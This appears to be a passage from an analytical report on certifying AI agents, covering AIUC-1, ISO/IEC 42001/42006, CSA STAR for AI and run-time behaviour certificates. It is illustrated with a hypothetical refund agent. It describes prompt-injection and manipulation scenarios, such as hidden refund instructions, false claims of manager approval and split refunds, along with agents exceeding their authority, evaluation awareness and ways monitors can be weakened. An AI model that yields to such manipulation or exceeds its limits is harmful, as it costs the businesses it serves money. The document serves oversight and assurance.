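After that, AIUC attacks the live agent with scenarios based on real incidents, looking for problems such as hallucinations, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. For example, a tester might write a complaint that contains a hidden instruction to refund $900. According to TecnoAndroid, AI runs the tests and analyses the results, and people make the final check. This saves a great deal of labour, but AI grading mistakes could affect thousands of results, so it matters how many results people check.

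In the last stage, an outside audit firm examines the evidence for the controls. Sensiba says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs as well as documents. For the refund agent, that would include the code that rejects payments above $200.

AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate, presumably taking the auditor's findings into account. AIUC says that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment, and Schellman (2026) says the same in announcing its partnership with AIUC. Limebear, however, writes that the auditor makes the decision.

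Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the customer-service agent business of the software company Intercom, says four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but technical tests are required at least every three months to keep it valid. Limebear doesn't explain what happens if an agent does badly in one of these tests.

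AIUC's part in fixing the gaps is a problem because it helps the client prepare and then tests and certifies the result. Schellman, by contrast, stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant. AIUC's help looks close to the consultancy that ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certification bodies to offer their clients. If AIUC's staff had suggested a limit of $200 per payment, they would have some reason to overlook later that it let split refunds through.

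AIUC tests the live system with its usual filters on, so the results don't show what the model would do if a filter failed. The requirements also don't address evaluation awareness, although a model that receives thousands of hostile messages in a short period may well detect that it is being tested.

### When the certified agent changes

If the shop gets its certificate in March, AIUC must test the agent again by June. By then the shop has a new model and a new instruction, and perhaps the new address tool. The June tests could be the first time anyone outside the shop examines these changes. If the shop makes a change just after one round of tests, AIUC might not test it for three months. At 10,000 claims a day, the agent would handle about 900,000 claims before then.

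The standard requires some internal checks. Under E004, the company must define which changes need formal approval and name someone responsible for each. The list should include a change of model, a material change to the agent's main instructions and the addition or removal of guardrails. C002 requires the company to test such changes before they go live. The shop's new model in April would need both approval and testing, and its new instruction in May probably would too. The published requirements don't oblige the shop to tell AIUC about either change, although its contract might.

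E004 also gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of a material change. That threshold is far too coarse for a behavioural boundary. If the agent's breach rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, its score for staying within limits would fall only from 99.9% to 99%, but breaches would rise from 10 a day to 100.

In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC is stricter. It recommends that financial institutions reassess the affected parts of a system after changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds, among other things. They would also reassess after a change in the threat environment, such as customers sharing wording that gets them $400 refunds, a case that Feng and colleagues' proposal missed. AIUC could make this advice a rule for its own certificate holders and require them to report each change within days.

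### Who holds the certificate

AIUC-1 holders include companies that build agents for others and at least one that uses such an agent. The table draws on Limebear; AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an online summary of the standard; and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), from the industry association's public register.

| Company | What its product does | Date | Published details |
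|---|---|---|---|
| Alpharun | Coaches sales staff and checks the quality of their work | Listed July 2025 | The version of the standard (1.0) |
| ElevenLabs | Lets companies build voice agents | Announced February 2026 | 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories |
| UiPath | Automates office work | March 2026 | More than 2,000 risk scenarios |
| Intercom | Answers customers' questions (Fin) | 2026 | None in AI Era's list |
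| Immobiliare.it | Answers property inquiries by voice | Not given | Certified in four weeks |

Alpharun's entry names the company and the standard, but not the model, tools or instructions that AIUC examined. It contains no test results or expiry date. The register gives 21 July 2025 as the date the entry was created or renewed, so a 12-month certificate issued then would have expired in July 2026. Alpharun may have renewed it without an update to the register, so a buyer would have to ask whether the certificate is still valid.

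ElevenLabs has published the most detailed figure. Limebear writes that its 5,835 tests demonstrated that the agents were robust, but doesn't give the number of failures or the pass mark. Limebear also says that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category and that the client receives a full report. A shop considering an ElevenLabs agent should ask to see that report.

The number of tests shows how much testing AIUC did, but without the number of failures it shows very little about how the agents behaved. A company could advertise 5,835 tests whether its agents failed 500 of them or none. The tests average only 417 per category. By the rule of three, the breach rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or 72 breaches a day at the shop's volume, even if the agents passed all 417. The true rate could be higher still if many tests were variations on the same scenario. Limebear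 also doesn't list the 14 categories, so readers can't tell how many tests concerned unauthorised actions.

It is unclear how far ElevenLabs' certificate covers the agents its customers build. The company's platform runs more than three million voice agents, according to AIUC's press release *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Customers build these agents for different jobs, from support to scheduling. A test of the platform can show that its filters work, but not that a particular customer has set a sensible refund limit.

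AIUC itself makes this argument to the Financial Stability Board, writing that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use of the product is properly configured and controlled. ElevenLabs' customers can get their own certificates, and Limebear says they start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, got one this way, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering work.

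That speed makes certification affordable for smaller companies. But two hours is little time to work out which situations could lead an agent to exceed its limits, unless other staff had already done so. A voice agent that answers questions about flats may not need much more time, but the refund agent probably would because it can spend the shop's money.

### Who accredits the auditors

In February 2026, Schellman became the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Sensiba names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other authorised firms. BSI offers an audit of operational controls for the AIUC-1 certificate through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

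AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, as Limebear confirms. Schellman, Sensiba and BSI all mention ANAB, the American accreditation body, on their pages about AIUC-1, but in each case the accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A reader could easily mistake it for accreditation to audit agents.

Sensiba's case shows how AIUC accredits auditors. The firm has provisional accreditation while it goes through a witness audit, in which an observer watches it assess a client. It will get full accreditation if it completes that audit to AIUC's standards. This is a reasonable test of the firm's competence, but it provides no outside check on AIUC. Although ANAB provides such a check for CISSP, AIUC's account of its certification model mentions no equivalent for AIUC-1.

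Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about security certifications for years, concludes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. He still advises buyers to treat the audit report as useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents, and he expects the certificate's value to become clearer as buyers and auditors gain experience with it.

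### Who chooses what to certify

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor can decide whether its product qualifies and which of its agents to submit. The requirements and controls of July 2026 still contain no definition. AIUC could easily add the one it proposed to the Financial Stability Board, which describes an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, choose and carry out actions.

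A definition wouldn't stop vendors from choosing the easiest agent to certify, though. Suppose a supplier sells the shop a refund agent and a second agent that helps customers who have lost their passwords. It gets only the first certified and puts the AIUC-1 badge on its home page. The shop might assume both have passed, although the second can do more damage. Zeltser recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC could make this easier by requiring the badge to link to a public statement of scope.

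The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser compares this with SOC 2, a widely used audit report on how service companies protect their customers' data. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he argues that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have damaged confidence in SOC 2. The same could happen to AIUC-1 as more firms join, because an auditor who reads the refund tool's code will take longer than one who accepts a description of it.

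AIUC's own testing offers some protection here. A client can shop around for a lenient auditor but not for an easier test, and the auditor can't change the test results. But this protection relies entirely on AIUC, which also has reasons to want clients to pass.

Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. That warning fits the two society requirements, which rely on the model developer's results. It fits the safety requirements less well, since three of them now call for outside tests every quarter.

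### What the insurance covers

In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company to use an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for voice agents. According to AIUC's press release, the tests gave insurers the information they needed to insure agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says that the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, and that traditional insurers back it.

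Air Canada suffered the first kind of loss when a judge ordered it to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) recounts. If the refund agent promised a customer a discount that doesn't exist, an insurance policy that covers hallucinations should help.

It is less clear whether the policy would cover a loss caused by the agent exceeding its authority. If a fraudster persuades it to pay $400 on a $200 claim, the agent hasn't necessarily invented anything or leaked any data. AIUC's release refers more broadly to insuring agents' actions, so the policy may cover such a loss too, but the shop would have to check the wording and exclusions.

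Ordinary insurance is an uncertain alternative. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), many existing policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover, and some newer ones exclude it entirely. The article also describes a property company that tried to insure its agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy.

AIUC has an obvious interest in this uncertainty. In July 2026 it published a report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in silent cover. According to PYMNTS, some people in the industry told the Financial Times that such warnings were overblown and helped to sell new policies. They may be right about the size of the problem, but other firms' decisions to exclude AI from cover suggest that it is real.

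Investors have backed the plan. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported in September 2026 that AIUC had raised $40 million. TecnoAndroid gives about €34 million for the latest round and €47 million in total, which is consistent with $40 million on top of the original $15 million.

Mark Neely, an adviser on technology and AI governance, argues that the insurance premium will serve as the audit, because an insurer that prices failures will discipline companies faster than any written framework. This could happen eventually, but insurers have very few claims from AI agents to learn from, whereas car insurers can price a driver's risk using records of millions of accidents. A low premium might also reflect a long list of exclusions, so the shop couldn't treat it as proof that the agent is safe.

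### One company in several roles

The most serious criticism concerns AIUC's multiple roles. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser reports that another critic, Zack Korman, sees conflicts of interest at every step.

AIUC has several conflicts of interest. If it makes the standard stricter, fewer companies will apply. If it fails an applicant, it may lose a customer for both the certificate and the insurance. And if an agent it has certified causes harm, an honest investigation might reveal a fault in AIUC's tests. By contrast, ISC2, which certifies human security professionals, doesn't sell insurance against its members' mistakes.

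Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies, which take payment from the companies whose debt they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is awkward for AIUC because TBPN Digest describes the standard as modelled partly on Moody's ratings, and Moody's is one of those agencies. Research on auditors who depend on the companies they audit is also relevant to AIUC's audit firms.

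According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that insurance makes them more careful, because losses caused by certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. A rating agency didn't have to pay when a bond it had rated highly collapsed, so this would be an important difference if true.

How true this is depends on who pays the claims. AIUC's press release says that "leading insurers" offer the policy, and TBPN Digest says AIUC works with existing insurers, which suggests its partners carry much or all of the risk. Firms that arrange insurance on behalf of others commonly earn a commission on each policy, and some observers believe AIUC does too. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because AIUC doesn't appear to have published how it divides premiums and losses with its partners.

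The difference matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy costs $100,000 a year, AIUC keeps 15% ($15,000), and a certified agent then causes a $2 million loss.

| Arrangement | AIUC's yearly income from the policy | AIUC's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commission only | $15,000 | $0 |
| Commission, and a tenth of any loss | $15,000 | $200,000 |

In the second arrangement, one bad certificate would cost AIUC more than 13 years of commission on that policy, so it would have a strong reason to test thoroughly. If AIUC earned only commission, it would make more money by certifying more agents, and its partners would pay for the mistakes.

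Even then, bad testing would shrink AIUC's insurance business, because insurers that paid too many claims would raise their prices or stop relying on its certificates. But this would take time, since insurers need a number of claims to tell bad testing from bad luck. AIUC is a young company that has just raised $40 million, and it is under pressure to grow much sooner.

The founders' argument also covers only losses that a policy pays for. Suppose the shop's policy has a deductible of $10,000, so the shop bears the first $10,000 of any loss. An agent that overpays ten customers by $20 every day would cost the shop $73,000 a year. But each overpayment is far below the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing unless the policy treats them all as one loss. The agent could then break its boundary 3,650 times a year without AIUC or its partners losing any money. The insurer therefore has a financial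 reason to prevent large losses, but not necessarily the small daily breaches that the shop also wants to prevent.

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence shared by many institutions. The warning applies equally to AIUC, since a weakness in its test scenarios would affect every agent it certifies.

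AIUC could make the founders' reply easier to believe by publishing its share of the losses, how many applicants it has turned down, and how many certificates it has withdrawn after quarterly tests. Newsmax reports that Armilla, another specialist in AI insurance, tests models before covering them and refuses anything to do with medical diagnosis. A similar record of refusals from AIUC would be good evidence that it is willing to lose business when an agent isn't safe enough.

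## STAR for AI and its draft scheme for agents

AIUC-1 rests on the authority of one young company. The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association whose public register lists some AIUC-1 holders, builds its STAR for AI programme on established international standards instead. The most relevant is ISO/IEC 42001, which deals with how an organisation manages AI. Certification to that standard doesn't cover how an agent behaves, but in March 2026 the Alliance drafted a further scheme that would.

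### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation has a working AI management system, the policies, objectives and processes by which it governs the AI it develops, supplies or uses. According to Tamura's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (2025), an organisation seeking a certificate first assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, then selects controls from an annex to the standard and lists them in a "statement of applicability".

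If the supplier of the refund agent applies, the audit has two stages. In Stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, the auditors read the supplier's documents and check that the system's design meets the standard. They might notice that the risk assessment omits fraudulent customers. The supplier usually has four to twelve weeks to fix such gaps before Stage 2. In Stage 2, which takes from three days to nine or more, the auditors check that the supplier does what its documents describe, for example by asking for the records of its last five model changes and looking for a test and an approval in each.

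The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return every year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the original audit and often covers only a sample of the controls. If the supplier became careless just after one of these visits, the auditors might not find out for a year, during which the shop's agent would handle about 3.65 million claims.

The audit can include evidence of how an agent behaves. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that India's accreditation body uses to check certification bodies, reproduces the rules for these audits. The rules require auditors to determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. If the supplier's objective is that fewer than one refund in 10,000 exceeds the customer's limit, the auditors have to look at its breach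 figures. But the supplier chooses the objectives, and could instead choose one that doesn't measure the agent's behaviour, such as training all its engineers in AI ethics by December.

### Rules for the certifiers

BSI (2025), the British national standards body, warned of a "wild west" in AI auditing. Hundreds of British firms offered to assess AI, and many of the services came from AI developers. To address this problem, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 that July. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

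| Subject | What ISO/IEC 42006 requires |
|---|---|
| Auditors' experience | Four years in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems |
| Auditors' training | 24 hours on auditing AI management systems, plus supervised practice on earlier audits |
| Independence | No consultancy for clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management |
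| Outsourcing | Not allowed, though a certification body may contract individual auditors |
| Access | No audit if the client withholds information that the auditors need, such as source code |
| Liability | Insurance or a similar arrangement, in proportion to clients' turnover |

The independence rule allows a certification body to point out that the supplier has no protection against split refunds, but not to recommend a particular fix. It also bars the body from carrying out a client's internal audit under another name. The rule would prohibit the kind of help that AIUC gives its applicants.

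The experience rule is weaker, because someone could satisfy it with four years in data protection and one year around AI systems, without ever having tried to make an agent disobey its instructions. Lead auditors need practice on at least three management-system audits, but until the end of 2027 information-security audits can count in place of AI audits. This is probably unavoidable with such a new standard, because the first auditors can't already have experience of auditing against it, but it means that a certificate awarded in 2026 may come from a team with little experience of auditing AI.

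The insurance covers damage that arises when an organisation fails to meet its obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, and NABCB's form specifies that this is not product liability. So a shop whose agent paid $5,000 to a fraudster couldn't assume that the certifier's insurer would refund the money.

### What the shop would learn from the supplier's certificate

Suppose the supplier passes and sends its certificate to the shop.

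| The shop's question | What the certificate tells it |
|---|---|
| Has an outsider checked how the supplier manages AI risks? | Yes, for the activities within the certificate's scope |
| Does the supplier test new models before customers get them? | Probably, if the statement of applicability includes such a control |
| Was the refund agent within the scope? | Only the scope and the statement of applicability can settle this |
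| How often does the agent exceed $200? | Nothing |
| Is the agent the same one as at the time of the audit? | Nothing |

The last answer follows from the rules on notice, which require a certified organisation to tell its certification body without delay about new owners, new key staff, or major changes to the management system and its processes. Replacing the refund agent's model does not count as any of these. If the supplier follows its usual procedure for approving a new model, the management system has worked as intended, and the certificate stays valid even if the new model is worse at staying within limits.

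To keep buyers from reading too much into a management-system certificate, ISO/IEC 42006 requires each one to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the supplier couldn't put the mark on the agent itself. The standard's final draft (ISO, 2025) explains that a separate product scheme can use the certificate as part of its evidence, which saves auditors from repeating the same checks. A scheme for refund agents could therefore accept the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of how the supplier controls changes, and its auditors could concentrate on testing the agent.

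### What STAR for AI adds

STAR stands for Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk. The Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI in October 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The programme uses the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of security and governance controls for AI services. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with 320 questions about them, according to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* by the audit firm Linford & Co.

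At Level 1, a company answers the questionnaire itself and publishes the answers on the Alliance's public register, and no auditor checks them. The company can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated service that assesses them and awards a badge. Such a service might flag that the company left out how it limits its agent's tools. It can't verify that the refund tool rejects a payment of $240, because it assesses only the company's description of the tool.

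Level 2 adds an outside auditor. It began on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to hold it (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes that initial version as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate combined with the questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score.

The Alliance has since added other routes. One, described in Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, offers Level 2 to companies that hold ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate for managing information security, and extend it to AI through the matrix. Another builds on a SOC 2 report. Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026), published in October, requires the auditor to submit the ISO certificates, which makes it harder for a company to post an outdated or doctored one.

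A buyer can therefore no longer assume that a company with the Level 2 badge has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The shop would have to look up which route its supplier took. Whichever route the supplier took, the auditors examined the company's controls, and the badge does not measure how often the refund agent breaks its limits.

### Plans for certifying agents

The scheme that the Alliance drafted in March 2026 would fill this gap. It appears on the Alliance's labs site, marked as a draft, and has three tiers. At the lowest tier, a company would itself assess one named agent system. At the next, an outside auditor would examine that system, including its behaviour. The highest tier would be continuous certification, with monitoring between audits.

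None of the three tiers for agents appears to be in operation. In November 2026 the Alliance's main page on STAR for AI listed only Level 1, Valid-AI-ted and the Level 2 routes. In April, Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) announced a catastrophic-risk annex to STAR for AI, to be introduced in four phases by December 2027, but no launch of the tiers. The draft gives the number of control objectives in the matrix as 243 instead of 247, presumably because it is based on an earlier version of the matrix.

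For now, the register covers agents by displaying another organisation's certificate, AIUC-1. Since June 2026, companies on the register that hold AIUC-1 have been able to add its trustmark to their entries, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The Alliance is one of AIUC-1's technical contributors, so its decision to display the mark isn't an independent endorsement. Like Alpharun's entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026) gives few details, and it doesn't say which of Fieldguide's products holds the certificate.

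The Alliance has also announced something closer to a CISSP for agents. It already awards people a credential called Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE). In March, it launched a foundation for AI security whose plans include a "TAISE-Agent Certification" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). This would extend professional certification to agents through reinforcement learning (training by reward), behavioural evaluation and "agent trust profiles". The announcement doesn't specify what an agent would have to do to pass. Including a training method in a certification plan is also odd, because if the foundation trained an agent to meet its requirements and then certified it, it would be assessing its own work.

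### The behaviour audit

The draft's second tier is the more developed idea. The auditor would test the agent against a documented specification of what it should do, using normal, boundary and adversarial scenarios. The scenarios for the refund agent might look like this.

| Scenario | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A customer returns a $60 jacket | Refund $60 |
| Boundary | A customer returns two $150 items from one order | Whatever the specification requires |
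| Adversarial | A customer with a $260 claim insists that a manager has already approved it | Pass the claim to a clerk and wait for an answer |

The boundary scenario is useful even before anyone runs it, because if an auditor can't fill in the last column, the shop hasn't finished its specification. The specification's wording also determines how hard the test is. If it lets the agent refund "reasonable amounts", almost nothing the agent did would count as a breach, so a buyer needs to read the specification along with the result.

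The auditor should report the three kinds of scenario separately. An agent that faced 100 of each and failed 20 of the adversarial ones but no others would score 93% overall, even though it gave in to one in five of the customers who tried to manipulate it.

The draft also sets qualifications for auditors. These matter more for a behaviour audit than for a management-system audit, because the auditor has to invent adversarial scenarios, and weak scenarios can make an unsafe agent look safe. ISO/IEC 42006 would be a reasonable minimum for independence and audit method, but the team would also need someone with a record of finding faults in agents.

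### Ninety days of logs

The auditor would also review at least 90 days of the agent's logs, where available. This is the draft's most valuable requirement because the evidence comes from real customers.

At 10,000 claims a day, 90 days of logs contain 900,000 claims. If a program finds no payment above $200 among them, the breach rate for that rule is at most about 0.0003%, or one breach a month. No practical number of staged trials would match that precision. The program could also search for two refunds on one order, to reveal split payments that a check on single payments misses.

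A person has to judge escalation, so the auditor can read only a sample. Suppose the agent mishandled 900 of the 900,000 conversations, or 0.1%. An auditor who reads 500 at random has only a 39% chance of finding even one of them. Choosing conversations where trouble is likely would work better. If the 10,000 in which a customer mentions a manager's approval contain 300 of the errors, reading 500 of those 10,000 should turn up about 15. But a sample selected this way can't give the overall error rate, so the auditor also needs to read some conversations at random.

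The logs have to be complete, but the company under audit supplies them. An auditor could compare the refunds in the logs with the payment company's records. A $400 refund that appears only in the payment records means either that the logs have gaps or that the agent can pay customers without the payment being logged.

Changes to the agent also make the logs weaker evidence. If the shop changed the agent in the middle of April, May and June, 90 days of logs ending on 30 June would cover four versions of it, and only the last two weeks would cover the current one. Those two weeks would still include 150,000 claims, which is plenty for checking the $200 limit, but far fewer conversations about delivery addresses, where the new tool could do harm. The logs should therefore record which version of the agent handled each claim.

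"Where available" sensibly allows for new agents, but one agent could pass with a record of 900,000 real claims and another with none. The certificate should state how many days of logs the auditor reviewed. A new agent could get a shorter-term certificate, due for review once it has 90 days of work to examine.

### Continuous certification

Under the draft's highest tier, monitoring would raise alerts between audits, and the company would have 30 to 90 days to resolve them. AIUC-1's tests, by comparison, run every three months, so a new fault could go unnoticed until the next round.

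Some delay is reasonable because many alerts will be false. Suppose one claim in 10,000 is a breach, and the monitor catches 90% of breaches but also flags 0.1% of the other claims. On an average day it would raise about 11 alerts, only one of them real, so the shop would lose its certificate on the first morning if every alert suspended it.

For a confirmed breach, though, 30 days is often too long. An agent that handles 10,000 claims a day and overpays on 0.1% of them would make 300 overpayments in 30 days and 900 in 90. The time allowed should depend on the harm. For the worst breaches, the company should have to switch off the tool involved the same day, and then have the 30 days to find the cause.

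Buyers would also need to know about the alert. If the certificate stayed valid throughout the window and the register did not show the alert, a shop could buy the agent on day 60 of an unresolved fault. The register could list the date and type of each confirmed alert without giving enough detail to help an attacker.

The definition of "resolved" also matters, because a company can stop an alert by fixing the agent or by making the monitor less sensitive. An auditor should therefore approve changes to the monitor, and replay the conversation that caused the alert to check that the agent now handles it properly.

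### A new model without a new audit

Under the draft, a company that makes a documented update to a certified agent would only have to send a notice and new questionnaire answers within 30 days. The company would need a new audit if it changed the agent's identity, tool permissions, memory (what the agent retains between conversations) or orchestration role (which other agents it directs or obeys).

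The list of changes that need a new audit doesn't name a new underlying language model. Read literally, it would treat the shop's three changes like this:

| Change | Consequence under the draft |
|---|---|
| April: new model | Notice and new answers within 30 days |
| May: instruction to settle complaints in the first conversation | Notice and new answers within 30 days |
| June: tool for correcting delivery addresses | New audit |

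One argument for this rule is that the four listed changes affect what an agent can reach, and therefore the most damage it can do. If the refund tool itself rejects anything above $200, no new model can refund $240. The rule also spares shops the cost of a full audit for every new model.

But much of the refund agent's boundary depends on the model's judgement. The model decides whether two claims are really one, whether a complaint needs a clerk, and whether an automatic reply counts as approval. Successive models can differ greatly in these judgements. Under the draft as worded, a company could install a model as unreliable as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, report it as an update, and keep a certificate based on its predecessor's behaviour. The agent could handle 300,000 claims before the notice was due. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would be stricter, since any change to the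 model can invalidate them.

The Alliance could close this gap without requiring a full audit for every new model. The auditor could rerun the scenarios from the last audit on a copy of the agent with the new model, which would take little human work. Suppose the old model breached the specification in 2 of 2,000 scenarios and the new one does so in 14. The shop would find out before any customer used the new model, and the auditor could concentrate on those 14 conversations. The company shouldn't see the scenarios in advance, and the auditor should replace some of them each time.

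## Behaviour certificates enforced while the agent runs

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 turn the certificate into a file that lists what the agent may do. Software outside the model checks each action against the file and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Engineers call this run-time enforcement. The certificates described so far do nothing while the agent is working, so if a certified agent tries to refund $900, only the shop's own software can stop the payment.

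### The file and the check

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a security framework for agents that includes "behaviour certificates". A certificate lists the tools, files and other resources an agent may use. It might let the agent read certain files but write none, or run only approved commands. The certificate loads with the agent, and checks in the program's code inspect the agent's tool calls, including the values passed to the tools.

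Lin, in *Security Declaration for AI Agents*, reproduces part of a real certificate, which someone proposed adding to an open-source chatbot project that Lin maintains. It names the agent's model, the two program files it covers and two tools, one for the weather and one for the time. A certificate for the refund agent might look like this:

```
agent:      refund-agent
model:      supplier's model, version 4
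tools:
  read_order:     allowed
  issue_refund:   allowed, up to $200 per order
  ask_clerk:      allowed
files:      returns policy, read only
commands:   none
all else:   refused
signed by:  the shop
```

The $200 limit is invented for this example. Lin's excerpt lists tools without limiting how the agent uses them, and Neelou and colleagues leave the detailed format of certificates to later research.

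Suppose a customer returns a $60 jacket. The agent reads the order, decides that the claim is valid and calls the refund tool. The software intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system. It checks that the tool is on the list and that this refund plus any earlier ones on the same order total less than $200, then lets the call through.

The next customer claims $260 and insists that a manager has approved it. The agent believes her and calls the refund tool for $260. The tool is on the list but the amount is too high, so the software blocks the call and returns an error.

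After the software blocks a refund, the agent could pass the claim to a clerk, as the shop requires, or tell the customer that she isn't entitled to anything. Both responses comply with the certificate. The shop could improve on this by having the software open a case for a clerk whenever it blocks a refund.

Neelou and colleagues would leave some rules to written policies, which the model reads along with the conversation. In their example of an assistant that processes invoices, the certificate prevents it from scheduling payments, while a policy tells it to get human confirmation for sensitive details such as bank accounts. They acknowledge that some models follow such policies better than others. A buyer therefore needs to know which limits the software enforces and which are only instructions to the model.

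### Possible actions and chosen actions

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, separates an agent's capabilities from its context. The agent's tools determine which actions it can take, and the conversation influences which ones it chooses. The model receives both as text, but software outside the model can treat them differently.

An enforced certificate limits what an agent can do, whatever it chooses. An auditor therefore needs much less evidence than for a certificate based on trials, which is a prediction of the agent's choices. Instead of running thousands of trials, the auditor can read the few lines of code behind the spending check, try payments of $199, $200 and $201, try two refunds on one order, and confirm that every payment passes through the check. The result still holds if the model is replaced or the agent knows it is being tested.

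Auditors would also need requirements for the enforcement software. According to Resilient Cyber, a specification called Autonomous Action Runtime Management sets out the components such software must have. The compliance company Vanta has donated the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance's foundation for AI security.

Enforcement also caps losses. At 10,000 claims a day, each on a different order, the refund agent can pay out at most $2 million a day. That is still five times what a shop that normally refunds $400,000 a day would expect, so the certificate should also limit the daily total. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, the agent's human owner signs a certificate that sets an expiry date and the largest transaction the agent may make alone.

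### A refund within the limit

Suppose a customer falsely claims that her parcel never arrived, and the agent refunds her $180. The agent used a permitted tool and stayed below the limit, so the software correctly lets the payment through. If 1% of daily claims were like this one, the shop would lose $18,000 a day without any breach of the certificate.

The certificate can't detect the opposite mistake either. An agent could reject every valid claim without exceeding its permissions, because the file lists what the agent may do but not what customers are entitled to.

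More detailed conditions would help prevent some fraud. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes requiring a mathematical proof that selected actions meet stated conditions. Software would check the proof before the action went ahead, in some versions without seeing the private data behind it. The shop could require proof that the customer paid at least $180 for the order and that the courier has no record of delivering it.

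Such a proof can use only facts that some system has recorded. If the courier left the parcel on a doorstep, no database shows whether the customer or a thief picked it up. The shop would still have to test the agent's judgement on claims below $200, which are probably most of its claims.

### What an outside signature adds

Neelou and colleagues let developers distribute certificates with their agents, and let organisations sign their own certificates after inspecting an agent. In ISO/IEC's terms, a file that the shop signs for its own agent is a declaration, not a certification. The software will block a $260 refund no matter who signed the file, so an outside signature does not improve enforcement. It is useful only if the signer has checked that the file contains the right limits.

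The security company Wallarm (2025) announced that it was leading the development of A2AS, and it also sells software that monitors agents against these certificates. According to Wallarm's *Behavior Cert*, the product can draft a certificate from an agent's recent behaviour for a person to review, edit and sign. This saves work, but if the refund agent had been splitting large refunds for a month, the draft could present split refunds as normal, and a busy manager might sign it. Neelou and colleagues warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

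An outside auditor could compare the file with the shop's rules and check that each tool does only what its name suggests. If `read_order` could also update addresses, the certificate would mislead buyers even though it correctly listed every tool. The certificate Lin received came from an outside issuer, A2AS.org, but Lin doesn't mention any trials of the agent.

*A2A Trust* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would require both an agent's owner and a policy authority to sign certain documents about the agent. They must use different keys so that one signature can't count for both roles. A single company could still control both keys, so a buyer would have to find out who the policy authority is.

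### Changing the agent and withdrawing its authority

Zhou's design reacts to new tools immediately. The certificate names the agent's model and includes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of its complete set of tools. Before granting access, the software recalculates the hash from the agent's current tools, and it refuses access if the two hashes differ. The shop's new address tool in June would void the certificate before any customer encountered the tool, and a person or organisation would have to authorise the agent again. The new model in April would also require a new certificate.

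Zhou's certificate would apparently remain valid despite the instruction added in May to settle complaints in the first conversation, because the hash doesn't cover the agent's context. An A2AS certificate applies, according to Lin, to a specific version of the program's code, so its validity would depend on whether the shop keeps its instructions in that code. In either system, the shop could sign a new certificate in minutes without testing the changed agent.

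Zhou's rules also cover agents that delegate to other agents. An agent can't pass on more authority than it has, so the refund agent couldn't get around its own limits by creating an assistant with higher ones.

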